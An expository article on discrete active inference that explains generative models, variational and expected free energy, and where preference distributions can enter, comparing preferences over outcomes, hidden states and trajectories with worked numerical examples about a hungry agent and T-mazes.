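# Preferences over outcomes, hidden states and trajectories in discrete active inference

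## The discrete model and the places where a preference can enter it

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that developed in computational neuroscience around the work of Karl Friston. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of how its sensations arise. It uses the model to infer what is probably happening around it and then to predict the results of its possible actions. It favours actions whose predicted results are close to the future it prefers. Researchers have used the theory to simulate reading, eye movements, addictive choice and hallucinations, and to control robots.

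Reinforcement learning, the more familiar approach to building agents, uses a reward signal to measure how well the agent is doing. In active inference, the designer usually specifies a probability distribution instead, and the agent works towards whatever has high probability under it. The distribution can be over what the agent observes, the unobserved states it infers using its model, or whole sequences of events. These choices give the agent different goals, even when the goals sound alike in English.

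Early versions of the theory used continuous quantities and continuous time. The discrete version uses finite lists of states, observations and actions, and time moves in steps. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in full. Its goals are short lists of numbers, so one can see exactly where they enter the calculation.

### A model of a hungry agent

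The standard discrete model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an outcome whose probability depends on the state, but never sees the state itself. The literature uses "outcome" and "observation" for the same thing.

Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, explain the model through an agent named Bob. Bob's stomach is either full or empty. He cannot look inside it, but he feels fed or hungry depending on the level of the hormone ghrelin in his blood. He can eat or sleep. Four arrays of numbers, conventionally labelled A to D, describe his situation. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

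The vector D holds Bob's beliefs about the initial state, before he has felt anything. Say he gives 0.25 to a full stomach and 0.75 to an empty one. The likelihood matrix A links states to outcomes, with one column for each state and one row for each outcome:

| | Stomach full | Stomach empty |
|---|---|---|
| Feels fed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Feels hungry | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The transition matrices B, one for each action, give the probability of each next state. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that eating always leaves the stomach full and sleeping always leaves it empty. The vector C holds Bob's preferences. In this version they are preferences over outcomes, with 0.8 for feeling fed and 0.2 for feeling hungry.

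D, B and A together make up Bob's generative model, the joint probability of every sequence of hidden states s and outcomes o, given his actions a:

P(o, s | a) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(s_τ | s_τ₋₁, a_τ₋₁) × ∏ P(o_τ | s_τ)

The first factor comes from D, the second group from B and the third from A. C supplies none of them.

Realistic models have the same parts in larger sizes. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a T-shaped maze, where the hidden state has two components, the agent's location (four values) and the arm that holds the reward (two values). The agent receives three outcomes at once: its location, whether it got a reward or a loss, and what a cue at the foot of the maze shows. The model also has a fifth array, E, for habits, which are standing tendencies to choose some action sequences whatever their predicted results.

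### The agent's model and the world it models

All of these arrays are inside the agent. The environment that produces the outcomes is separate and is called the generative process. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) treats it as a second POMDP, without rewards, that serves as the ground truth. The model and the process can differ internally, but they must share an interface, meaning that the process accepts the agent's actions and the model predicts the kinds of outcome that the process emits.

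The environment and the agent's model of it can differ a great deal. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), who introduce the widely used software library *pymdp*, note that the environment need not be a POMDP, as long as it takes actions and returns outcomes that the model has rows for. Their own demonstration runs well despite a small mismatch. In the third of its three states, the environment picks one of three outcomes with equal probability, but the agent's likelihood matrix gives those outcomes probabilities of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45.

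Learning can narrow such a gap, but it isn't guaranteed to. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls. When the agents learned all the parts of their model at the same time, they generally ended up repeating a single turn, left or right, forever. Their internal states had become statistically independent of what they observed. Such an agent still computes probabilities for a variable called a hidden state, but the variable carries no information about the track.

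Researchers disagree about how closely the model should match the process. Some hold that a successful agent comes to mirror the structure of its environment, and others that a much simpler model is enough if it supports the right actions. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* makes part of the second view precise: a model and a process can emit the same observations over time, and so be equivalent in behaviour, while having quite different internal states. Da Costa and colleagues allow that the hidden states in a model "may or may not exist in the external world".

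This tolerance is harmless for prediction and often useful. It matters more when somebody attaches a goal to a hidden state. In the computation, "stomach full" is only the first column of A. That column is about Bob's stomach because of some relation between the model and the world, and the arrays do not contain that relation. The pointers problem is the problem of saying what the relation consists in, and it comes up again after the ways of writing preferences have been described.

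### Entropy and KL divergence

Nearly every formula in active inference combines two quantities. The entropy of a distribution P measures how uncertain it leaves one:

H[P] = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The "full" column of Bob's likelihood matrix, 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325 nats. The "empty" column, 0.2 and 0.8, has an entropy of about 0.500 nats. The maximum for two possibilities is 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair coin. So a full stomach gives Bob a slightly clearer signal than an empty one.

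The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[P ‖ R] = Σ P(x) ln (P(x) / R(x))

If Bob eats, his model predicts that he will feel fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. His preferences are 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the prediction from the preferences is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), which is 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037 nats. If he sleeps, the prediction is 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is 0.832 nats.

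The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Bob's 0.037 arises because eating would make him feel fed a little more often than C specifies, so exceeding the preferred probability also increases the divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and exchanging them in the eating example gives 0.044. If R gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under P, the divergence is infinite. A designer who wants to discourage an outcome without forbidding every action that risks it therefore has to give that outcome a small positive probability.

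### From beliefs about the present to a choice of action

Suppose Bob feels hungry. Bayes' rule combines D with the "hungry" row of A: a full stomach gets 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, an empty one gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and dividing by their sum, 0.625, leaves beliefs of 0.04 and 0.96. In a large model that sum runs over every possible sequence of states, and the agent cannot compute it. So it starts from an approximate distribution Q and adjusts Q to lower a quantity called the variational free energy:

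free energy = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

The first term (complexity) measures how far beliefs have moved from the prior, and the second (accuracy) measures how well they account for the outcome. Free energy also equals KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o). Since ln P(o) does not depend on Q, lowering the free energy pushes Q towards the exact posterior, and the free energy can never fall below −ln P(o), which is called surprise. If Bob feels hungry and keeps his old beliefs, his free energy is 0.743 nats. If he changes them to 0.04 and 0.96, it drops to its minimum of 0.470, which is −ln 0.625. C plays no part in this calculation. Heins and colleagues point out that preferences matter only when the agent selects a policy, because only future outcomes are still open.

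A policy is a sequence of actions. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) had agents look four steps ahead in a grid of nine squares, which gave 256 policies to evaluate. Each policy has a score, the expected free energy G, and lower is better. G is usually the sum of risk, which is the KL divergence of the predicted future from the preferred one, and ambiguity, which is the expected entropy of outcomes given the state. For Bob, eating scores 0.037 + 0.325 = 0.362 and sleeping scores 0.832 + 0.500 = 1.332.

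The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

Here π is a policy, the sum runs over all policies, and γ is a precision parameter that sets how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. Bob eats with probability 0.73 when γ = 1 and 0.98 when γ = 4. When policies have several steps, the agent can add up the probabilities of all the policies that specify a given action for the current step, and take the action with the largest total. Some versions also include habits, or evidence about which policy the agent has been following, in the softmax.

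### Forecasts, preferences and the two meanings of P(o)

The score G compares two distributions over the future, which Champion, Bowman and colleagues call the forecast distribution F and the target distribution T in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. They assume that the forecast starts from the agent's current beliefs about the state, moves forward with the generative model's transition matrices, and produces outcomes with the model's likelihood matrix. The forecast therefore changes with the policy and with everything the agent has learned, while the target, or preference distribution, usually stays the same for every policy.

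Torresan and colleagues stress that the designer generally has to supply the preference distribution in advance, since most active inference agents cannot learn what they should aim for. They add that bringing the forecast close to the preferences achieves the goal only to the extent that the agent's beliefs reflect the environment's dynamics. If Bob's B matrices wrongly had sleep filling his stomach, going to bed would score very well but leave him hungry.

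A preference differs from the marginal likelihood as well as from a forecast, but the field's notation has often obscured this. Many papers write P(o) for the preferred distribution over outcomes, although P(o) is also the standard notation for the marginal likelihood, the probability that the generative model gives to an outcome after summing over hidden states. Da Costa and colleagues use the symbol both ways, as the model evidence in their account of perception and as the preferred distribution in their formula for risk over outcomes. The 2021 paper that introduces Bob does the same. Heins and colleagues describe goals as a prior P(o) inside the generative model, but the factorised model they then write down, like Bob's above, has no factor for it.

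The reason for this habit is that, on Da Costa and colleagues' account, an agent's model may contain an optimism bias, which assigns preferred sensations a higher probability than they would otherwise have. Acting to bring about preferred sensations is then the same as acting to avoid surprise. A model of a healthy human body, for example, should predict a temperature near 37 degrees, which is also the temperature the body works to maintain. If a creature is already in the state it needs to be in, one distribution might represent both its predictions and its preferences.

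Before Bob feels anything, however, his model gives hunger a marginal likelihood of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.625, while his preferences give it 0.2. He expects to be hungry but would rather not be, and he needs two distributions to represent this. Champion and colleagues therefore argue that preferences over outcomes are not part of the generative model. The model's only marginal distribution over outcomes is the marginal likelihood, which the other arrays already fix.

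They also show what follows from conflating the two. Their example is a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Friston, which compares the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs, and which identifies the preference with the model's evidence. One of the paper's derivations splits a joint distribution into a posterior over states and a marginal over outcomes, then treats the marginal as the preferences. If the joint is the ordinary generative model, the preferences must equal the marginal likelihood, which nobody wants to require. If the joint is instead a special one that contains the preferences, the derivation works only if that joint's posterior matches the ordinary posterior, P(s | o, C) = P(s | o). Suppose the posteriors match and the two joints also share the likelihood P(o | s).

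By Bayes' rule, each posterior is the likelihood times a prior over states, divided by the probability of the outcome. The ordinary model uses P(s) and P(o), and the model with preferences uses P(s | C) and P(o | C). If the two posteriors are equal, the likelihood cancels and P(s) / P(s | C) = P(o) / P(o | C). The right-hand side doesn't depend on the state, so the two priors are proportional, and since both sum to one, they are equal. The agent's prior beliefs about the state would therefore have to be the same as its preferences about the state, so Bob, who thinks his stomach is probably empty, would have to prefer it empty.

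This seems to rule out treating the two as one distribution in general. They might coincide in a special case. Some of Friston's later work defines the preferred distribution as the steady state to which a system returns after disturbance, and the marginal likelihood of a system already in that state might describe the same thing. But an agent that is planning how to recover from a disturbance is not in its steady state, and Champion and colleagues keep the two distributions apart for that reason. The error seems to be confined mostly to older presentations. Recent papers tend to give preferences their own symbol. Torresan and colleagues use P*, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which models how people read data visualisations, uses p*(o).

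### Three places for a preference

A designer can put the preference distribution on outcomes, hidden states or trajectories. Langer and colleagues put it on outcomes, giving their racetrack agents a preference for observations in which the body touches no wall. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) puts it on hidden states, with every combination of location and energy level equally preferred except those with zero energy, which get a low probability. A preference over trajectories covers whole sequences of states or outcomes, and can be specified, for instance, with a separate distribution for each time step that traces out a path to follow. The choice affects what the agent can be said to want. A drug that lowered Bob's ghrelin would satisfy a preference for feeling fed, which is an outcome, but not a preference for a full stomach, which is a hidden state.

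## Preferences over outcomes

Most discrete active inference agents have preferences over outcomes. With C as the preference distribution, the expected free energy of a policy π for a single future step is

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o | s)]]

Q(o | π) and Q(s | π) are the agent's forecasts of the outcome and the hidden state under policy π. The first term of the score is the risk over outcomes, and the second is the ambiguity. If a policy has several steps, the agent adds up the steps' scores. According to Da Costa and colleagues, SPM, an academic software package from University College London, computes this version.

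### Information gain and pragmatic value

The same score has a second form, which Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, describes as the most common one. To reach it, first write out the KL divergence in the risk term:

risk = Σ Q(o | π) ln Q(o | π) − Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o) = −H[Q(o | π)] − E[ln C(o)]

Adding the ambiguity and collecting the two entropies gives

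G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − ( H[Q(o | π)] − E[H[P(o | s)]] )

The bracket is the agent's uncertainty about the coming outcome, minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the hidden state. As a single average over states and outcomes, it equals E[ln P(o | s) − ln Q(o | π)]. Bayes' rule then allows a substitution:

P(o | s) / Q(o | π) = Q(s | o, π) / Q(s | π)

So the bracket also equals the average of ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π), which is an expected KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the state after and before the outcome:

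G(π) = −E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]] − E[ln C(o)]

The first expectation is the information gain, or epistemic value. It measures how far the agent expects the next outcome to shift its beliefs about the hidden state, and it is never negative. The second is the pragmatic value, the average log-probability of the forecast outcomes under C. The equality is exact if the agent forecasts outcomes with its own likelihood matrix and updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference.

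In models too large for these sums, an agent can estimate the information gain by simulation. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a procedure in which the agent simulates an observation it might receive, updates its beliefs as if it had received it, measures how much they changed, and repeats this many times.

Bob's two actions from the previous section lead to states he can predict with certainty, so he has nothing to learn from how he feels afterwards. Suppose he can also have a snack, which leaves his stomach full half the time and empty half the time. In nats, the scores are:

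| | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Pragmatic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.037 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.362 | 0.362 |
| Snack | 0.159 | 0.413 | 0.275 | −0.847 | 0.572 |
| Sleep | 0.832 | 0.500 | 0 | −1.332 | 1.332 |

The snack's pragmatic value is exactly halfway between the other two, but its G is better than halfway because Bob would learn something about his stomach from how he felt. The snack itself would have created the uncertainty that this resolves. Information gain therefore favours gambles with observable results as well as genuine investigation.

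The second form also shows that when a policy leads to a known state, only the pragmatic value counts, so more of the favoured outcome is always better. Risk alone doesn't show this. Eating has a positive risk because it overshoots C, whereas a meal that left him in a state where he felt fed with probability 0.8, matching C exactly, would have zero risk. But that meal's ambiguity would be 0.500, and it would score worse than ordinary eating. Spreading forecasts over several outcomes can help the score only when the agent is unsure of the state.

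### How much information is worth

Both terms are in nats, so a nat of one counts as much as a nat of the other. A small maze in Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrates this. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, with equal probability, and an arrow at the cue points to the cheese. The agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. It plans only one step ahead, so it cannot work out that the cue would lead to the cheese later. It still visits the cue, because reading the arrow is worth one bit of information, or 0.693 nats, and entering an arm is worth none.

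How reliably the agent checks the cue first depends on C. If cheese is as far above the arrows in log-probability as shock is below them, the gamble and the cue have the same pragmatic value, and the agent favors the cue by 0.693 nats. If cheese is 3 nats above the arrows and shock only 1 nat below, the gamble is worth 1 nat more than an arrow on average, and the agent enters an arm without checking the cue.

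Wei makes the trade-off between reward and information explicit in the preference by setting C(o) proportional to exp(λR(o)), where R(o) is the reward for outcome o. Information then has a weight of 1/λ relative to reward. With a large λ the agent mostly pursues reward, and with a small λ it may keep collecting information that is useless to it.

Wei also offers a reason for including the information term. An ideal planner in a partially observable environment accounts for how later observations will change its choices, so it already values information that improves them. The basic active inference agent evaluates fixed sequences of actions and ignores this benefit. Wei proves an upper bound on how far such an agent falls short of the ideal planner, and the bound is lower with the information term than without it. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the term, because a lower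 upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, enough to single out one of seven equally likely states, whereas the cue in the maze yields about a third of that.

### Writing the preferences down

Designers usually give each outcome a relative log-probability rather than a probability, and a softmax turns the list into a distribution. Only the differences between the values affect the result. Bob's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a difference of 1.386, and doubling that difference would give 0.94 and 0.06.

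Agents often receive several kinds of outcome at once, called modalities, and C has a separate list for each. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), one agent acts on a beam and observes how strongly the beam's sensors respond on a six-level scale. Higher levels have larger log-probabilities, so the agent tries to deform the beam as much as it can. A second modality helps the agent infer what context it is in. The designers had no preference among this modality's readings, so they gave them all the same log-probability.

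In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference (BTAI3MF)*, Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022) handle indifference differently, by setting the preference distribution for a modality without preferences equal to the agent's forecast. They describe this as "liking whatever we predict will happen". The agent searches a tree of possible action sequences, and its expected free energy is a sum of risks and ambiguities over modalities, so a modality without preferences contributes zero risk.

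The two conventions produce different agents. Under a uniform preference over n readings, the risk is ln n − H[Q(o | π)]. Adding the ambiguity gives ln n minus the information gain, and since ln n is the same for every policy, the agent still favors informative readings. Under the other convention, only the ambiguity is left. A cue that reveals the hidden state without error and a blank wall that always looks the same both have zero ambiguity, so this modality gives the agent no reason to choose the cue. Champion and colleagues' experiments could not have exposed the difference, because each observation was an exact copy of a hidden state and there was nothing to investigate.

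Their task shows why separate preference lists are sometimes not enough. The agent sees a shape in an image and has to move squares to the bottom-left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. With one preference over shapes and another over positions, it would favour the same corner for every shape. The agent therefore uses a single preference distribution over a group of modalities, here shape, horizontal position and vertical position. It solved the task completely, in about 2.6 seconds per run, while the best earlier version reached 98.6% and took 17.5 seconds. It was faster mainly because it handled the five observed variables separately instead of listing all 760,320 of their combinations.

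### Reward as one more observation

A designer who already has a reward function can keep it by adding an observation modality whose value is the reward. The agent treats the reward like any other observation, and C assigns higher probability to higher rewards. If C(o) is proportional to exp(λR(o)), the pragmatic value is λ times the expected reward, minus a constant that is the same for every policy. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review of deep-learning versions of the theory, notes that some researchers have reused the reward functions of standard reinforcement learning environments in this way.

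The T-maze that comes with the *pymdp* library follows the same pattern. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the agent has preferences only about its reward reading, which can be none, cheese or shock.

Wilson and colleagues go further and propose counting information gain only over the modalities that the agent has preferences about, so that it explores only what matters to it. If this means the information carried by the reward reading itself, an agent planning one step ahead would lose its reason to visit the cue, where the reading is presumably always "none". The proposal would therefore have to count information about later reward readings, and the agent would need a longer planning horizon.

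They also stress that preferences in active inference are log-probabilities, not rewards. This matters less for the pragmatic term, since subtracting a constant turns any reward function over outcomes into a log-probability. The bigger difference from reinforcement learning is the information term. In both frameworks, if the agent receives the reward as a reading, its preference is for the reading, so a display stuck at its maximum would satisfy it.

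### Why designers choose outcomes

Da Costa and colleagues write that preferences over outcomes are most useful when the agent doesn't yet know its generative model, or when the set of hidden states is still changing. They describe agents that start with spare hidden states and use them when they encounter something unfamiliar, such as a cat when they have seen only birds. Other agents merge or delete redundant states. If preferences were over states, each new state would need its own entry, and someone would have to decide how strongly the agent should prefer it. Preferences over outcomes need no change, because the set of possible outcomes stays the same as hidden states are added or removed.

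This suits living things. According to Da Costa and colleagues, people are born preferring certain ranges of body temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose, and the rest of the model develops around these preferences, which experience does not revise. A newborn has receptors for such quantities long before it has any concept of food or shelter, so evolution could in principle have specified the preferences at the level of the receptors. This argument works well for quantities that a body senses fairly directly. Strictly, though, the outcome is the receptor's signal and the temperature is a hidden state, so the preference protects the body only while the signal follows the temperature. Da Costa and colleagues make the same distinction between a sensation of warmth and the heat source behind it.

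Engineers have a related reason to define preferences over outcomes. When a neural network learns its own hidden states, nobody may know what they represent, which makes it hard to specify preferences over them. According to the review of deep-learning versions, a designer who uses outcomes needs only a snapshot of the environment in the desired condition, but few artificial agents have used such preferences because high-dimensional observations are hard to match. A robot given a photograph of a tidy room as its preferred outcome would, in effect, also prefer the light and shadows in it. A reward reading avoids this problem, but somebody has to build the reward.

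Wilson and colleagues add a philosophical reason. Many philosophers explain intentional action by a belief about how the world is and a desire about how it should be. Wilson and colleagues argue that in the discrete model, the agent's posterior over hidden states plays the part of belief and its preferences over observations play the part of desire. The agent can believe it is in one state while desiring an outcome it has not yet received, and anyone can inspect the two separately to explain what it did. This separation is useful, but a preference over hidden states would provide it too. The argument therefore supports keeping the preference distribution separate from beliefs, whatever it is defined over.

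Outcome preferences can also change over time. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* gives each time step its own preference distribution over sensor states, so an agent can prefer one reading now and another later.

### Future outcomes as hidden variables

In the standard scheme, C affects behaviour through the scores of policies and has no influence on what the agent believes will happen. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, propose an alternative. An outcome that has not yet occurred is unobserved, they reason, so the agent can treat it as one more hidden variable and hold beliefs about it. The preference distribution then becomes a factor in the generative model, multiplying the likelihood of each future outcome. For each future step the agent minimises

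KL[Q(s | π) ‖ predicted s] + risk + ambiguity

where "predicted s" is the distribution that the transition matrices give. The last two terms are the familiar ones. The first is a cost for believing in a future other than the one the transitions predict.

The generalised agent is appealing because it minimises a single quantity in both perception and planning. The standard agent minimises variational free energy when it perceives and expected free energy when it plans, and theorists have to argue separately for the second. For outcomes that have already occurred, the generalised agent's preference factor is flat and the quantity it minimises reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so C does not affect how the agent interprets evidence it already has.

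Because the agent can lower its risk by believing in states that produce preferred outcomes, it shifts its beliefs about the future towards those states until the penalty for contradicting the transitions outweighs the benefit. If Bob plans a snack and looks no further ahead, the transitions give him a 0.5 chance of a full stomach. If he minimised generalised free energy, he would put that chance at about 0.66. Parr and Friston call this an optimistic distortion and connect it to evidence that people are optimistic about their own futures. They suggest that people have to believe they will have dinner in order to shop for the ingredients.

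In a comparison on a T-maze with a cue, the standard and generalised agents both went to the cue first and then to the correct arm, but their expectations differed along the way. At the first step, the standard agent expected to stay at the cue after reading it, whereas the generalised agent expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. This optimism about the later step also slightly raised the probability it gave to being in the arms at the next step.

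In the simulation, which used a single maze, the two schemes produced different beliefs but the same behaviour. It is less clear whether the behaviour ever diverges in an important way. Parr and Friston show that the equation for choosing between policies has the same form in both schemes, but the beliefs that go into it are different, so divergence seems possible in principle. The generalised scheme also makes the agent harder to understand. The agent's forecast in the standard scheme can be read as what it expects to happen, but in the generalised scheme the forecast also includes the agent's preference, which one would have to subtract to recover the prediction.

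The calculation also depends on keeping track of how outcomes and states are related. Parr and Friston note that the information-seeking part comes from their dependence on each other. In the paper that introduces Bob, Champion and colleagues show that an agent that approximates its beliefs by treating all the unknown variables as independent can seek out unambiguous states and become indifferent to whether the outcomes are ones it prefers. The approximation can therefore remove the effect of C, however carefully a designer fills it in. They compare the resulting behavior to the repetitive movements common in autism.

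### What an outcome preference cannot distinguish

Wei's analysis includes a step that reveals the main limit of the formulation. Since outcomes depend on hidden states through the likelihood matrix, any preference over outcomes gives each state a value:

u(s) = Σ P(o | s) ln C(o)

The pragmatic value of a policy is the average of u(s) over the states the agent forecasts. For Bob, u is −0.362 for a full stomach and −1.332 for an empty one. If two states have the same column in A, they have the same u, whatever numbers the designer puts in C.

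Suppose Bob can fill his stomach with water, and that this makes him feel fed with probability 0.9, just as food does. "Full of water" and "full of food" are separate states in his model, but their columns are identical. Moving probability from one to the other changes neither his forecast of how he will feel nor the ambiguity. The whole score for that step therefore stays the same, and Bob has no reason to choose food if he plans only one step ahead.

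Bob can still care about the difference if it affects later outcomes. Suppose that waiting for an hour empties a stomach full of water but not one full of food. If Bob plans two steps ahead, the second step scores 1.332 after water and 0.362 after food, where lower is better, so he eats. He then prefers food only because of how he will feel in an hour. He would be indifferent again if the consequences came after his planning horizon or never affected what he senses.

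A real example comes from the shape-moving experiments, where some of the earlier agents observed positions only in blocks of eight pixels. They could not distinguish an ellipse at horizontal position 24 from one at position 31, in the corner where it belonged, so they moved it down and finished the task in the wrong place. With the coarsest blocks, the two earlier versions solved at most 86% and 89% of the task. Their models also lacked separate states for the two positions, but adding such states would not have changed the agents' preferences as long as the observations stayed the same.

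A designer can get around the limit by adding a modality whose readings differ between the two states, such as a blood glucose sensor for Bob. If no such sensor exists, the agent needs a preference over the hidden state to value the difference for its own sake.

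## Preferences over hidden states

If a designer defines C over hidden states, Bob can care about what is in his stomach even when no sensation would ever tell him. C then has one entry for each state, and the score of a policy for a single future step is

G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term is the risk over states, and the second is the same ambiguity as in the outcome version. Da Costa and colleagues treat this form as the main definition of expected free energy. The agent computes this risk directly from its forecast of the state, so the likelihood matrix A has no effect on the risk.

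This removes the difficulty with water and food. Suppose C assigns probability 0.7 to a stomach full of food, 0.1 to one full of water and 0.2 to an empty one. When an action leads to a known state, its risk is minus the logarithm of that state's preferred probability. The risk is 0.357 nats for food and 2.303 nats for water, and the ambiguity is 0.325 nats for both. Bob therefore chooses food, even if he plans only one step ahead and food and water will always feel the same.

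With only two states, and preferences of 0.8 for a full stomach and 0.2 for an empty one, Bob's earlier options score as follows:

| | Risk over states | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.548 |
| Snack | 0.223 | 0.413 | 0.636 |
| Sleep | 1.609 | 0.500 | 2.110 |

It may seem odd that a snack, which leaves him empty half the time, has the same risk as a meal. Writing out the divergence explains it:

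risk = −H[Q(s | π)] − E[ln C(s)]

The snack has a worse average log-preference (−0.916 against −0.223), but it spreads the forecast evenly over two states, and the entropy of that forecast adds 0.693 nats in its favor. For an agent with preferences over states, uncertainty about where it will end up counts in an option's favor, which has consequences in larger problems.

### From preferred final states to a score

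The derivation in the appendix to Da Costa and colleagues' paper assumes that at some future time, usually the end of the policy, the agent's state follows the distribution C, whatever the agent observed at the start. The aim is to find the probabilities Q(π) over policies that would bring this about.

Averaging the forecasts over policies gives the overall distribution of final states, Q(s) = Σ Q(π) Q(s | π). The assumption is that Q(s) equals C(s). Da Costa and colleagues then define a score in which the ambiguity has a weight β:

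G(π; β) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + β E[H[P(o | s)]]

β = H[π | s] / H[o | s]

The numerator of β measures how uncertain somebody who knew only the final state would be about which policy the agent had followed. The denominator is the average uncertainty about the outcome, given the final state. When one averages G over policies, the denominator cancels and the ambiguity term becomes H[π | s], or −E[ln Q(π | s)]:

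E[G] = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln C(s) − ln Q(π | s)]

By Bayes' rule, Q(s | π) / Q(π | s) = Q(s) / Q(π). Substituting this gives

E[G] = E[−ln Q(π)] + KL[Q(s) ‖ C(s)]

The divergence is zero only when the final states follow C, so the average score equals the average surprise of the policies exactly when the agent reaches its preferred distribution. A natural way to satisfy this equality is to give each policy a probability of exp(−G), which is where the softmax rule comes from.

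If Bob can only eat or sleep, his final state reveals which he did, so β is zero and only the risk counts. The two values of exp(−G) are then 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to one. If Bob picks his actions at random with those probabilities, his stomach is full exactly 80% of the time.

With the snack as a third option, the exponentials no longer sum to one and the softmax rescales them. If the scores use only the risk, Bob has a full stomach with probability 0.667. Adding the ambiguity with a weight of one raises this only to 0.686. The result in the appendix equates two averages and doesn't guarantee that a softmax over the scores will match C. An agent that always takes its most probable action won't match C either, since Bob would then eat every time.

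The standard expected free energy is the case β = 1. Da Costa and colleagues associate β = 0 with simple physical systems that follow a single path, so one can infer the route from the end point. People and mice can reach the same place in many ways, so for them β is greater than zero. This doesn't imply that β equals one, and for that value the appendix relies on earlier work in physics, including Friston's 2019 monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics*. The derivation therefore gives a stronger reason to include some ambiguity than to give it the same weight as risk.

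### KL control and the role of ambiguity

If the agent observes its state directly, each state produces one definite outcome and the ambiguity is zero. The score reduces to

G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)]

Engineers use the name KL control for choosing actions by this quantity. Full observation is sufficient for the reduction but not necessary. If every policy leads to the same expected ambiguity, the ambiguity term adds the same constant to every score and doesn't affect the choice.

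When the state is partly hidden, dropping the ambiguity term can make an agent less likely to reach its preferred state. The agent can steer towards that state only if it can tell roughly where it is, and the risk term does not measure how easy that will be. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) tested this in a maze with two routes. The direct route takes four steps but crosses a cell where the agent may drift and a patch of fog where it cannot tell one cell from another. The other takes eight steps, and every cell along it is recognisable. Both planners knew the maze and had the same preference for the goal. The one that minimised expected free energy took the long route in all 30 runs. The one that planned from preferences alone went into the fog and reached the goal in 18.

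The ambiguity term can also hurt performance. When Waldeck's agents had to learn the likelihood matrix from scratch, every unvisited cell looked as ambiguous as possible. A planner that counted ambiguity, but not the value of learning about the matrix, bumped into the wall beside its starting point in all 500 episodes. The full score also includes novelty, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters. With novelty included, the agent reached the goal in about 96% of episodes. An agent that still has to learn its likelihood matrix therefore seems to need more than risk and ambiguity.

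Low ambiguity is also different from useful information. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare ambiguity to the streetlight effect, in which people who have lost their keys at night look first under the lamp, where they can see whether the keys are there. In their T-maze example, the agent has preferences over states and starts in the middle. One upper arm pays $1,000, the other costs $1,000, and a cue in the bottom arm shows which arm pays. They report that the agent visits the cue first, because the cue is safe and shows where the reward is.

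The listed numbers seem to produce a tie instead. The log-preferences for the two upper arms are equally far above and below neutral, so gambling on an arm has the same risk as visiting the cue or staying put. Each combination of location and reward position also determines the observation, so ambiguity is zero everywhere. A heavier penalty for the loss would discourage the gamble, and an unpredictable signal in the middle would give the agent a reason to leave it. With the setup as described, though, only an agent that planned in advance how to use the cue would have a reason to visit it.

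### From states to outcomes, and back again

At least one early discrete model put its preferences on states and had no ambiguity term. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, simulated a waiting game in which an agent can accept a low offer or hold out for a higher one, at the risk that the offer disappears. The hidden states include having accepted a low offer and having accepted a high one. A vector c gives the preferred probability of each final state, and the log-probability of a policy is

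ln P(π) = −γ KL[P(final state | present state, π) ‖ c] + constant

This is KL control with a precision γ, a connection Friston and colleagues make themselves. They split the divergence into expected utility, which is the average log-preference, and the entropy of the final state, which they call an exploration bonus. An agent with flat preferences would maximise this entropy and so keep its options open. The bonus doesn't reward learning about the present situation. The agent uses outcomes to infer which state it is in, but a policy's score doesn't depend on how informative future outcomes will be.

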